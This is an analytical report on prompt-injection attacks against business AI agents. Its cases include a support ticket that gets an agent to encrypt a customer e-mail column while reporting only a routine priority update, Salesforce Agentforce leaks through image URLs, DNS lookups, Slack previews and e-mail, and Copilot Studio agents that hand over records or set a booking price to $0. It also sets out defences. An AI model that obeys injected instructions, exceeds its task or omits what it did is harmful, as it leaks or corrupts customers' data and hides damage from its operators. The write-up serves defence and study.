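In the earlier ticket tests, the attacker had to get the stolen data onto a page they could open. An attacker who only wants to change records doesn't need to get any data out, so the damage is done once the agent has run the command.

Tampering can also go unnoticed, because the agent may still do its normal work and send a normal reply. A company can often undo a change, unlike a leak, but only if it knows the change happened and still has the old value. That depends on logs and backups set up beforehand.

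### The ticket that encrypted a customer table

In a second ticket test, TrendAI used an agent whose only job was to read new support tickets and give each one a priority. A scheduled task started it at regular intervals, with no employee involved. The researchers ran it in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model and a Postgres database. The agent had ordinary permission to write to the database, so this time they didn't need the flaw in the read-only connector.

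The attacker used the public support form to file a ticket containing instructions for the agent. On its next run, the agent followed them before setting the ticket's priority as usual. It enabled pgcrypto, an encryption extension for Postgres, and overwrote every address in the customer table's e-mail column with ciphertext, using a passphrase the attacker had chosen.

If a business identifies its customers by e-mail address, this stops logins immediately. Password resets also fail because the software no longer has an address to send the link to, and order confirmations and other automatic messages bounce.

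The operator saw none of this. According to TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III*, the agent reported only that "The latest ticket has been updated with priority '3'", which was true. The researchers were partly responsible for the omission, because the agent's standing instructions told it not to explain its database operations. A real company might well give the same instruction to keep reports short.

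TrendAI argues that ordinary access rules don't stop such an attack, because the agent was allowed to update the column it encrypted. But an agent that sets ticket priorities has no reason to write to the customer table. TrendAI also recommends a login that can change only the priority column, which would have blocked the encryption. Column permissions are less useful when the agent's job is to update customers' contact details, because it needs to write to the e-mail column, and a permission that allows one correct change also allows ten thousand wrong ones.

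The attack also worked with Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and in two other agent programs. Newer models have since replaced all six models tested. TrendAI expects newer models to refuse some wordings but thinks the underlying problem will remain, though its test provides no evidence about them. The researchers revised the ticket until it worked reliably, and they don't report how often it worked on each model.

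According to TrendAI, the security firm Sysdig described a real intrusion in July 2026 in which an AI agent encrypted a live database. That agent was working for the attacker and had to break in first. In TrendAI's test, the victim's own agent did the encrypting, and the attacker only had to fill in a form.

### Getting the addresses back

The same passphrase encrypts and decrypts the addresses, so a company that finds it can reverse the damage. The company can look for it in the ticket, unless the attacker has since edited or deleted the ticket. The passphrase will also be in the record of the agent's tool calls, if the company keeps one.

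TrendAI suggests a third place to look for the passphrase, the write-ahead log, in which Postgres records every change so that it can repair its files after a crash. According to TrendAI, this log keeps SQL commands word for word, so a responder might find the passphrase in the encryption command. This appears to be a mistake. On the Postgres developers' mailing list, van de Meent (2023) told a user that the log stores the effects of commands, such as a new row on a certain page of a certain file, and not the commands as such.

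The log could still help a responder recover deleted text. *Extracting SQL from WAL?* (Rouhaud, 2023) describes recovering a customer's data after an incident that left little except these logs. Rouhaud could extract the contents of newly inserted rows because one copy of the database's files had survived and nobody had changed the structure of the tables. The attacker's ticket was also a newly inserted row, so a responder might find its text, including the passphrase, in the log even after someone has deleted the ticket. TrendAI doesn't report trying this.

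Postgres can write the text of commands to a separate log, but the default setting is "none", according to the reference site postgresqlco.nf. A company that turned on this logging before the attack would have a record of the encryption command, including the passphrase.

Recovery is also possible without the passphrase. *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, in the official PostgreSQL manual, explains how to restore a full copy of the database files and then replay the write-ahead log up to a chosen moment, in this case just before the encryption. This requires an unbroken series of archived log files going back to the start of the backup.

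Many companies may not have an archive of their Postgres write-ahead log. Archiving is off by default, and turning it on requires a restart, according to *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a blog series on Postgres settings. Without archiving, Postgres reuses old log files, which TrendAI says can happen within minutes or hours on a busy database. Hosted services such as Amazon RDS usually archive the log automatically and keep several days of it.

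PostgreSQL can only rewind a whole group of databases this way, not a single table, so restoring in place would also erase every order taken since the attack. It would be better to restore onto a spare machine and copy the old e-mail column back. A company with only a nightly export can recover the addresses as they were the night before. A live replica would not help because it copies the encryption along with every other change.

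Recovery fails if the passphrase is gone and every remaining backup dates from after the attack. TrendAI warns that encrypted data can spread into backups, though this is less likely when customers start complaining that they can't log in.

### The passport that collected other people's details

The same team also attacked an agent through an uploaded document. Banks have to verify who their customers are, a process known as KYC ("know your customer"), and TrendAI built a small system to do it:

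1. The customer uploads a picture of a passport.
2. Text-recognition software converts the picture to text. The language model never receives the picture.
3. An agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, picks out the name, date of birth, document number and other fields, and saves them in a database.
4. A web page shows the saved fields to the customer, who confirms that they are correct.

Customers could see only their own record, but the agent could read and change every customer's record. The researchers added instructions to a passport image, and the recognition software passed them to the agent as part of the document. The agent looked up other customers' recent passports and copied their details into the issuing-authority field of the uploader's record. The confirmation page then showed those details to the uploader.

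Here the tampering itself created the exit channel, so blocking outgoing mail and images would have helped no more than in the ticket tests.

The system didn't check what the agent wrote into a field that should contain only the name of a passport office, and it didn't stop the agent from accessing other people's passport records. For the second problem, TrendAI recommends row-level security limited to the current customer, which would have returned only the uploader's own row. The test used SQLite, which doesn't have that feature, so a company with this design would have to change databases or enforce the limit in the connector.

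One successful passport could be a fluke, so the researchers produced 200 different texts and tried each once on 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek (Park, *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*).

The results are hard to interpret because TrendAI published a chart of "full" and "partial" successes without defining either term or giving an overall success rate. A partial success might mean that the agent leaked only some of the details, or that it read other people's records but never copied them anywhere, in which case the attacker got nothing.

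In words, TrendAI says only that most of the major vendors had at least one model that produced a full or partial success on at least one text. With four vendors, three such successes in 2,600 runs would make that true, although the real number is probably higher. Park advertised the test as an attack "reproduced across 13 frontier models", which is a much stronger claim.

The chart could also understate the risk because models don't answer the same way every time. A text that failed on its only attempt might have worked on the next, and an attacker who can upload another passport can keep trying.

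Both tests are good evidence that these attacks are possible, but weak evidence about how many companies are exposed, because TrendAI built both systems and decided what each agent was allowed to do. TrendAI also has a commercial interest, as it was promoting a product called Agentic Governance Gateway in March 2026.

A test on a commercial product helps with the first objection but not the second. AppOmni, which also sells monitoring for AI agents, attacked ServiceNow's Now Assist using an account that could create tickets but not read other users' tickets. An administrator then had an agent categorise the attacker's ticket. That agent got a second agent to copy the contents of a ticket the attacker couldn't read into the attacker's own, much as in the passport test. Both agents had the administrator's rights, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was turned on.

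In other trials, an agent gave the attacker's account the administrator role. This changed a few records but could expose far more than one copied ticket. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Like Atlassian, AppOmni recommends an approval step. It also advises customers to keep harmless agents in separate teams from powerful ones.

### Changes that look like ordinary work

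Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* demonstrated a less conspicuous form of tampering than encrypting a whole table. Its target was Einstein, Salesforce's assistant for employees. The attacker submitted support cases through a public web form. When an employee asked Einstein about open cases and followed up with a routine question, Einstein replaced the contact details of every customer. The attack only works if the company has given Einstein a tool for updating contacts, which it doesn't have by default.

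The new addresses belonged to a domain the attacker controlled, and each contained an encoded copy of the original address, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. The attacker could therefore tell whom each message was for. By forwarding the messages, an attacker could read a company's correspondence for weeks while customers kept receiving their mail.

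Zenity Labs and Salesforce disagree about whether this attack still worked when the research came out. Zenity wrote that it did and that Salesforce had given no date for a fix. Salesforce told the trade publication SecurityWeek that it had fixed the issue on 11 July 2025, some weeks before Zenity presented the attack at the Black Hat conference (*Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*).

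A change to a single record could be even harder to spot. Suppose the kitchen shop gives its agent a sixth tool, which edits open orders. An attacker submits a ticket that gets the agent to change the delivery address on a stranger's order for a $400 stand mixer. The buyer reports that the mixer never arrived. The courier's records show a successful delivery, and the address on the parcel matches the one in the database, so an employee investigating the complaint would probably suspect the buyer.

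Refund status is another target. If the agent changes an order from "refunded" back to "paid", a second refund looks legitimate.

TrendAI recommends several ways to detect tampering, including decoy records that no honest task would touch and fixed rules that raise an alarm. These would work well against the encrypted table and badly against the mixer:

| Check | Every e-mail address encrypted | One delivery address changed |
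|---|---|---|
| Decoy customer in the table | Raises an alarm, because the command changes every row | Stays silent |
| Alarm when the agent installs an extension or alters a table | Raises an alarm when the agent switches on pgcrypto | Stays silent |
| Approval screen showing the number of rows affected | Shows the whole table | Shows one row, like any honest change |
| Log of tool calls with the text that triggered them | Shows the ticket and the command | Shows that a stranger's ticket led to the change |

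Only the last check helps with the mixer, and only if somebody reads the log, which an employee investigating the complaint would have a reason to do. The database's own log wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't record which ticket the agent was reading at the time.

Records that the agent can't edit are also useful. The payment provider has its own list of refunds, and comparing it with the shop's orders every night would expose the order that was changed back to "paid". The buyer has a confirmation e-mail with the original address. Whenever a delivery address changes, the shop could notify the buyer, using contact details that the agent can't edit, so that the buyer can object before the parcel leaves.

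Restoring a backup is a poor way to repair this kind of damage. Restoring the whole database to correct one address would also undo every legitimate change made since, and the shop would first have to work out when the address changed. The shop should instead keep a history of each order that records the old value, the new value and the message the agent was handling. An employee could then correct the record in a minute, but couldn't recover a mixer that had already shipped.

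## Salesforce Agentforce: customer records leaked through a public web form

Zenity's attack on Einstein began with a public form for support cases. Salesforce offers a similar form for sales enquiries, called Web-to-Lead. Between September 2025 and September 2026, three security firms published attacks that used this form to get customer records out of Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Noma Security published ForcedLeak first, followed by Capsule Security's PipeLeak and Zenity Labs' SalesBleed. Each time, Salesforce addressed how the data had got out, and none of the reported fixes changed the form.

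A lead is a record of a possible customer. If the kitchen shop used Web-to-Lead, a hotel that wanted forty kettles could fill in a trade enquiry on the shop's website, and Salesforce would turn the entry into a lead in the shop's CRM. The hotel wouldn't need an account. An employee could then ask an agent to read the lead and draft a reply.

### ForcedLeak: a question in the description field

Noma's researchers looked for a field with enough room for instructions. According to their report, which Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak* on a security forum, the name, company and e-mail fields held between 40 and 80 characters each. The description field held 42,000. The attack then went as follows:

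1. The attacker submits the form, with instructions for the agent in the description field, laid out as a list of questions.
2. Salesforce saves the entry as a lead. Nothing else happens until someone asks about it.
3. An employee asks the agent to check this lead, respond to the person's questions and draft an e-mail with the results.
4. The agent reads the description, treats it as part of the task, and queries the CRM for the e-mail addresses of the company's leads.
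5. The agent ends its answer with an image. The web address of the image contains the e-mail addresses it has just found.
6. The employee's browser tries to load the image. To do so, it sends the full web address to the server named in it, where the attacker reads the data in a log.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything, and the image can be blank. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated the method on Microsoft's Bing chatbot two years earlier, in June 2023, according to Zenity. Aim Labs described ForcedLeak as a variant of EchoLeak, a similar leak it had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2025).

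Noma wrote both the attacker's text and the employee's request, and adjusted the wording of the request until it suited the attack. The request told the agent to answer the lead's questions, so the agent had some reason to treat the description as a list of tasks. An employee who asked only for the lead's phone number might not have triggered the leak. Still, a company would buy such an agent to answer enquiries, and an attacker can submit the form many times.

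### A trusted domain for five dollars

Salesforce defended against step 6 by sending its pages with a Content Security Policy, an allow-list of the domains the browser may load images from. The browser refuses every other domain. A list of forbidden domains would be nearly useless here, because an attacker can register a new domain for a few dollars.

The policy had 22 entries, mostly domains belonging to Salesforce and its messaging service Slack. The registration for one domain with "salesforce" in its name had lapsed, and Noma bought the domain for $5. Browsers displaying Agentforce's answers would then load images from Noma's server, because the policy still listed the domain and browsers could not check who owned it.

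The purchase may not have been necessary, because the policy also allowed the entire hosting domains of Amazon and the image-hosting company Cloudinary, and outsiders can rent space on both. Noma didn't report trying either, so it is unclear whether an attacker could have collected data there.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. The flaw was initially rated 9.1 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws, and later 9.4, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The score reflects how much damage a flaw could do and how easily, but it doesn't measure how many companies lost data.

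Salesforce took back control of the expired domain, which closed the hole Noma had used. It also added a second allow-list check by enforcing its Trusted URLs list on the output of Agentforce and Einstein from 8 September 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation*. If an agent's answer contains a link or image from a domain that isn't on the list, Salesforce's software removes the address before the employee's browser can use it. Noma published its findings on 25 September. A Salesforce spokesperson told the news site Salesforce Ben that the patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs".

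That statement is accurate but narrow. The patches limited where the agents' output could go, and Salesforce did not claim that the agents had stopped following instructions in leads.

Customers can add their own domains to the list, which makes it harder to keep the list restrictive. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, an entry applies to the company's whole Salesforce installation, not only its agents, and a wildcard entry can cover every address under a domain. A marketing employee who adds a domain to make a web page display properly has presumably also given the agent a new place to send data. Someone also has to notice when a listed domain expires, which Salesforce itself had failed to do.

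### PipeLeak: the same form, with e-mail as the way out

Capsule Security published PipeLeak on 15 April 2026, less than seven months after ForcedLeak. Like ForcedLeak, it targeted Agentforce through a public lead form. When an employee asked the agent to review a lead, the agent followed the instructions in it. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes how the agent fetched lead records in bulk and emailed them out. Capsule found no limit on the volume, according to Claw Times.

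Trusted URLs could not have stopped this, because it checks the agent's answer for web addresses, and here the agent put the data in the body of an e-mail. PromptArmor, a firm that assesses the risks of AI products, says more generally that Salesforce's link redaction "covers one channel" and that an agent's tool calls need other defences, such as human approval.

Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the route by which the data leaked "configuration-specific", because customers could have required a person to approve outgoing emails. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and blamed insecure default settings.

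Capsule was right to criticize the defaults. Companies often leave settings unchanged, and an agent that reads strangers' text and can send mail without approval is dangerous even if its optional controls are good. Capsule's objection to requiring human approval is weaker. A salesperson who reads a draft before sending it loses some time, but would probably notice that a reply to one hotel contained the details of two hundred other customers. Salesforce later told VentureBeat that it had fixed the specific scenario and that agents now ask for confirmation before e-mail actions by default, Claw Times reported. The new default addresses Capsule's complaint by adding the approval step that Capsule disliked.

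When Capsule published, Salesforce had issued no public advisory and no CVE number, the identifier for an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Customers needed a notice to know that they should search their old leads and outgoing mail for signs of an attack, even though they didn't have to install a patch themselves because Salesforce runs Agentforce on its own servers.

Capsule had described a demonstration, but the title of the OECD's entry in a database of AI incidents, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), suggests thefts from real companies.

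### SalesBleed: data inside a domain name

Zenity Labs reported SalesBleed to Salesforce on 1 June 2026 and published it on 24 September, almost exactly a year after ForcedLeak. The attack again entered through Web-to-Lead. This time the data left through web addresses, the channel Trusted URLs was supposed to control.

Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the attack used the domain name system (DNS). Computers on the internet reach each other by number, so a browser must look up a site's number before it can load anything from it. Unless a nearby server has stored the number, the request is passed on to a server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore record lookups of names under it.

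Those names can carry data. An agent could write an image address whose domain name starts with a customer's name and deal size and ends in the attacker's domain. The lookup alone sends both facts to the attacker, even if no connection follows. A domain name can have at most about 250 characters, so a long customer list takes many lookups, but the details of a few large deals fit into one.

A correct allow-list check would have caught such an address, because the attacker's domain wasn't on the list. The fault was in how the software read addresses. According to Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, it mishandled some domain endings and special sequences of characters. Redaction software has to find each web address in the agent's answer and identify its domain before it can check the list. If it fails to recognise an address, it leaves the text unchanged. The browser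 then recognises the address under its own rules and looks up the domain.

Both leaks got past an allow-list. In ForcedLeak, the browser applied the list correctly, but the list included a domain that Salesforce no longer owned. In SalesBleed, the software failed to apply the list, and nothing suggests that the list itself was wrong.

Agentforce could also tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content even though the request had already been sent. This is worse than no message, because an employee who reads it has no reason to report a leak.

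Zenity also found a way to send the data out through Slack. When someone posts a link, Slack immediately fetches the linked page to show a preview. The agent posted a link to the attacker's server with the data in the address, and Slack's servers sent the data there by fetching the page. The Content Security Policy didn't block this because it only restricts the employee's browser, and the request came from Slack's servers.

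The leak through Slack previews was also known before. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the same leak in a connector that Anthropic had already retired and gives it a severity score of 9.3. The entry appeared in July 2025, eleven months before Zenity's report to Salesforce.

### What the agent could reach

ForcedLeak's demonstration took e-mail addresses from leads. Zenity's went further because it attacked a ready-made Agentforce assistant for general CRM work, which could query both leads and accounts, the records of companies a business already deals with. Zenity wrote instructions to retrieve company names and deal sizes, but noted that it could have requested anything the agent's Query Records tool could reach, which in a typical installation also includes contacts.

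Antipov adds that the agent stayed within the access rights of the employee using it. An agent used by a salesperson with access to one region's accounts could therefore have leaked only those accounts, while one used by a sales director might have leaked every region's. As with Atlassian's connector, this restriction limits the damage but doesn't prevent the leak.

The attack worked only if an employee asked the agent about new leads or the company had an agent that processed them automatically. Nobody had to click on a link, but Poireault goes a little too far in writing that the attack needed no interaction from the victim. The attacker could wait, because the lead stayed in the database and every later question about it gave the instructions another chance to work.

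Another part of SalesBleed used Agentforce for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords, rather than for data theft. The agent could reply in Slack threads without asking for confirmation or clearly showing who had prompted the message. A lead from a stranger could therefore make it post a phishing message among colleagues who had reason to trust it.

Poireault reports that Salesforce repaired the address check on 18 August 2026, and Antipov reports that Zenity confirmed the repair on 19 August. From 20 August, Slack messages showed who had triggered them. By 21 September, 112 days after the report, the agent also had to ask the user before posting, and Zenity confirmed that the whole attack no longer worked. In *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, 三村 (2026) found no CVE number for SalesBleed and no sign in the published material that anyone had used it in a real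 attack.

### Why Salesforce closed the exits

Salesforce's responses follow a pattern:

| | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 25 September 2025 | 15 April 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| Entrance | Public lead form | Public lead form | Public lead form |
| Exit | Image from an expired but trusted domain | E-mail sent by the agent | Image addresses and Slack previews that got past the address check |
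| Main change | Domain recovered, Trusted URLs enforced | Confirmation by default before e-mail actions | Address check repaired, confirmation before Slack posts |

There is a good argument for restricting where the agent can send data, because malicious input is hard to filter. A lead form has to accept free text from strangers, and honest customers also write questions and requests in it. Software that looks for malicious instructions has to judge what a text means, and an attacker can keep rewording it. Noma recommended checking and cleaning what people enter, which may stop careless attackers. Shortening the description field would help less than it seems, because the text Noma used would have fit in 500 characters.

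The routes by which data can leave are easier to control than the instructions an agent reads. An attacker can make the agent write anything, but other software has to load the image, send the email or post the message. A programmer can put a fixed rule before each of these steps, like the address comparison that failed at Meta. There are also fewer routes out than ways to phrase an instruction, so a company can at least try to list them all.

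The record since September 2025 is the main argument against relying on this. Researchers found another way to get data out within seven months and several more within a year. Each new tool that can send data adds another route, and Agentforce needs many tools to be useful. An attacker needs only one route that the defender has failed to secure. Microsoft has had the same problem. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three new no-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot in December, after Microsoft had already dealt with EchoLeak.

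Blocking the routes by which data can leave would not have stopped the phishing messages in Slack, and it does not remove the malicious leads. Noma sensibly advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious entries, because instructions in a lead planted before a fix can still reach an agent afterward.

An allow-list can fail even when it is current and the software reads addresses correctly. OpenAI points out that a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance describes such a case in Microsoft Copilot, where the list allowed Microsoft's own search engine, Bing, and Bing passed the request on to the attacker. OpenAI also warns that strict lists cause frequent false alarms. People stop reading these, just as they stop reading approval requests.

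OpenAI's alternative is to check the exact address rather than the domain's reputation. Its software fetches an address automatically only if OpenAI's own index of the web already contains it. An address that an agent has just made up from a company's customer list won't be there, so this rule would have stopped the image in ForcedLeak whoever owned the domain. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* concludes that the rule makes attacks more complicated but doesn't solve the problem, since some ways around it remain. The rule would also prevent the kitchen shop's agent from automatically loading parcel-tracking links, which are different for every customer and don't appear in any public index.

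Salesforce could also have limited what the agent can read while it handles a lead, the same remedy as for the Jira tickets. Noma listed weak limits on the agent's queries among the causes of ForcedLeak. The agent needs only the hotel's entry and a price list to answer the hotel about its forty kettles. Such a limit wouldn't work for every task. If a sales manager asks which of this month's leads are hotels, the agent has to read hundreds of strangers' entries, and the shop would still depend on blocking the ways the agent can send data out.

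## Microsoft Copilot Studio: a customer-service agent that e-mailed out its records

In early 2025 Zenity tested a customer-service agent that started work whenever an e-mail arrived and could send e-mail on its own. An attacker could e-mail it a request for customer data and receive the data in reply, without anyone at the company being involved. Most of the attacks on Salesforce's agents, by contrast, worked only after an employee asked about the malicious lead.

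Zenity built this agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making AI agents without programming. The builder writes instructions in plain English, connects the agent to data and tools, and publishes it.

### A copy of McKinsey's agent

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. According to the first part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the agent monitored a mailbox for clients' requests, looked up each client's earlier projects, chose a consultant suited to the request and e-mailed that consultant the details.

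Zenity's researchers built a simpler agent of the same kind as McKinsey's instead of attacking McKinsey. It had a mailbox open to anyone, a file showing which employee looked after which customer, one tool that fetched records from Salesforce, and another that sent e-mail. The Salesforce data came from a test installation, as Mitchell reported in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (2025), so no real customers were affected.

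If the kitchen shop ran such an agent, the hotel that wanted forty kettles would write to the sales mailbox. The agent would find the hotel's earlier orders and forward them with the message to the right salesperson, who would answer the hotel. The agent would need to e-mail only the shop's staff, but Zenity's e-mail tool accepted any address.

### Four e-mails

An outsider doesn't know what an agent can reach or what its files are called, so the attacker began by asking:

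1. The first e-mail got the agent to reply with the name of its customer file.
2. The second got a list of its tools. The list included the Salesforce tool and an internal Copilot Studio search tool that works behind the scenes.
3. The third asked for the contents of the file by name. The whole file came back within seconds.
4. The fourth told the agent to fetch customer records with the Salesforce tool and send them to the attacker. The reply contained dozens of complete records.

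The second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the theft of an entire CRM, which is true only of a small test system. The customer file had about ten rows, and the reply with the Salesforce records held as many as would fit in one e-mail. Zenity estimated that the agent could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time. At that rate, stealing a list of 50,000 customers would take 500 e-mails. An attacker could automate the process, though somebody might notice the traffic.

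The agent sent the records out in its own e-mails, so the attacker didn't need a hidden image or an expired domain. Restricting the agent to company addresses would have blocked all four replies without affecting its normal work. An agent that answers customers directly can't have that restriction, so the company has to limit which records the agent can open for each sender.

Zenity recommends listing the addresses that may trigger an agent. This works for an agent that serves a few known suppliers, if nobody can forge their addresses, but not for a mailbox meant to receive e-mail from new customers.

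### Microsoft's fix

Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft, which rated it critical, confirmed it in March, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 bounty. Zenity tested the fix the next day and found that its attack e-mails no longer worked.

Microsoft did not explain what it had changed. Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier, a program that tries to recognise prompt injections and keep them from reaching the agent. Zenity also wrote that Microsoft had blacklisted the particular message Zenity had used. Unlike a blacklist, which stops only the listed text, a good classifier also stops some new texts.

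Either way, a successful retest with the same e-mails shows only that Microsoft blocked those e-mails. To find out whether the agent had become harder to attack, someone would have to send it many newly worded attacks before and after the fix and compare the success rates. Zenity argued that another wording would always get through, since an attacker can change the topic, tone or language, but it didn't publish one that did.

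The agent could also still read every customer record and e-mail any address, so one message that got past the classifier could do as much damage as before.

Zenity's team used a search tool called powerpwn to find more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, according to *Pwn the Enterprise*, an August 2025 summary of the findings. Mitchell wrote that these agents "remain wide open to similar prompt injections", but the count doesn't establish that, because Zenity didn't report attacking them. Many may well have been vulnerable, though the count also doesn't show how many had access to private data that an attacker could steal.

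Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from alarming findings. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports but still calls this one "sobering reading".

### A check between the model and its tools

Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity presented the attack at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. He said that agents often have one filter for input and another for output, but "there's no filter between the LLM [large language model] and its tools" (Wagenseil, *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*, 2025).

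An input filter scans the stranger's e-mail and must detect an attack from its wording, while an output filter scans the agent's answer. In Zenity's test, the agent sent the records out through a tool call that gave the e-mail software the recipient and the contents, so a filter that checks only the answer would miss the leak.

The following month Microsoft released a preview of an optional check on tool calls. Before each one, Copilot Studio sends the details to a separate security program, which allows or blocks the call. The program can be Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or one written by the company using the agent.

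In a guide for developers, Microsoft gives an example in which a user asks an agent to e-mail a customer called John Doe. The agent looks up the right address but also adds a stranger's address as a blind copy, which John Doe wouldn't see. Zenity ran its test before this check existed, but the same information would have exposed the fourth e-mail:

| What the check receives | Microsoft's example | Zenity's fourth e-mail |
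|---|---|---|
| The request | A user wants to e-mail John Doe | A stranger asks for customer records |
| Results of earlier tool calls | John Doe's address | Dozens of Salesforce records |
| The tool the agent wants to use | Send an e-mail | Send an e-mail |
| The values in the call | John Doe's address and a hidden second recipient | The stranger's address, with the records in the message |

The company could write a fixed rule that blocks any call with an outside recipient, however the attacker words the request. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, calls such limits "hard boundaries", in contrast to soft ones that an attacker can get around with the right wording.

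A well-placed check isn't necessarily a hard boundary. Defender evaluates an action's intent as well as its destination, and it can misjudge intent. The check also receives the model's stated reason for choosing the tool. If injected text has misled the model, that reason may sound innocent, so the check shouldn't give it much weight.

Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario close to Zenity's, in which an agent processes every message sent to an invoice mailbox. One message contains hidden instructions to search the agent's files for unrelated data and e-mail it to the attacker. Defender blocks the search, which is better than blocking the outgoing e-mail because the agent never reads the data. In another scenario, someone asks a public support chatbot what it can do, much as Zenity's first two e-mails did, and Defender blocks the tool calls that follow. Microsoft does not report how many attacks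 Defender catches or how many legitimate requests it blocks.

The check must return a result within one second. If it takes longer, the agent proceeds as if the call had been approved. This keeps customers from waiting when the security program is slow, which is sensible for a question about opening hours but a poor choice for an e-mail containing dozens of customer records.

By default, the agent continues when the check fails or is late, but Microsoft tells administrators they can choose to block the request instead. A later note in the same instructions still says that the agent proceeds after one second. A company that relies on the stricter setting should test it by switching off the security program and checking whether the agent still proceeds.

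Companies also have to turn the check on. Microsoft scheduled the check's general release for 10 December 2025, according to a notice republished by itelio. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* explains that administrators have to coordinate to set it up with Defender. The customer's messages and the results of earlier tool calls go to whoever runs the check, which may be another company in another country.

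### The trip that cost nothing

The day after that planned release, the security company Tenable published its own test in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), which describes a travel-booking agent that could create, look up and change reservations. The agent kept the bookings in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing files and lists, along with invented customer names and credit card numbers. According to SecurityBrief US, the agent's instructions required it to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking.

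The researchers first asked the agent which tools it had, and it refused to answer. They then used a variant of a known prompt injection to rephrase the question as if it were part of the agent's own instructions, and the agent listed all its tools.

Obtaining other customers' card details was even easier. The lookup tool returned one reservation at a time, and Tenable had expected this to limit each user to a single reservation. The researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, and the agent called the tool three times and put all three customers' card details in one reply.

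This is the same failure as the kitchen shop's agent giving out the address on order 4472. The lookup tool needed only a reservation number, and the numbers were sequential, so they were easy to guess. Limiting the tool to one record per call didn't help because the agent could call it again. The requirement to verify identity was only in the agent's instructions, so nothing stopped the lookup when the model didn't follow it.

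To get the free trip, Tenable used the agent's tool for changing reservations. The tool was meant to let customers move their dates or add a guest, but it could also edit other booking fields, including the price. The researchers told the agent to change the price from $1,000 to $0, and it did.

The builders unintentionally let customers set prices by giving the agent a general editing tool and relying on the model to use only the appropriate part of it. If the tool had accepted only new dates and a number of guests, the agent could not have carried out the request, however the customer phrased it. Ordinary software could then have calculated the price.

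Tenable recommends limiting which fields an agent can change and moving sensitive data into separate stores. Separate storage would have protected the card numbers, which an agent doesn't need in order to change a date. *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*, published by the IT news site Petri, likewise blames overly broad permissions and ambiguous actions.

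The test changed a booking record, but Tenable doesn't describe a payment step, so the test doesn't show that someone could have taken the holiday. A travel company that compared bookings with payments might have caught the change before departure.

A check before each tool call could have rejected the $0 price with a simple rule, because the price is visible in the call. To stop the three lookups, the check would also need data on which reservation belongs to the person in the chat, because each one resembles an honest customer's lookup.

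### Leaks after the first fix

Tenable got a variant of a known injection to work months after the April fix, which suggests that Microsoft's filters still missed familiar attacks. Tenable typed its request into a chat, whereas Zenity sent an e-mail, so the result doesn't directly test that fix.

Capsule Security, which later published PipeLeak, reported another Copilot Studio leak on 24 November 2025, seven months after Microsoft's fix for Zenity's attack. The new attack, called ShareLeak, came in through a SharePoint form and sent data to servers the attacker controlled, CSO Online reported. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10. Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times.

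MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, classifies ShareLeak as command injection, a category that includes SQL injection. The label helps customers who track flaws by number, but it may give them too much confidence in the patch, because prompt injection has no fix like the one for SQL injection.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant for employees, has similarly needed repeated fixes. The three ReLeak attacks that Simonovich reported all began with an e-mail that the victim didn't have to open. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that the assistant ran. Microsoft closed these routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), and the researchers knew of no real-world attacks. One lesson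 in that report is that a documented block on outgoing traffic had failed.

Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* adds that, in independent research, Copilot Studio's injection filters and data-protection policies detected leaks but did not block them. An alert may help a company investigate afterwards, but when an agent sends e-mail within seconds, no one has time to stop the leak.

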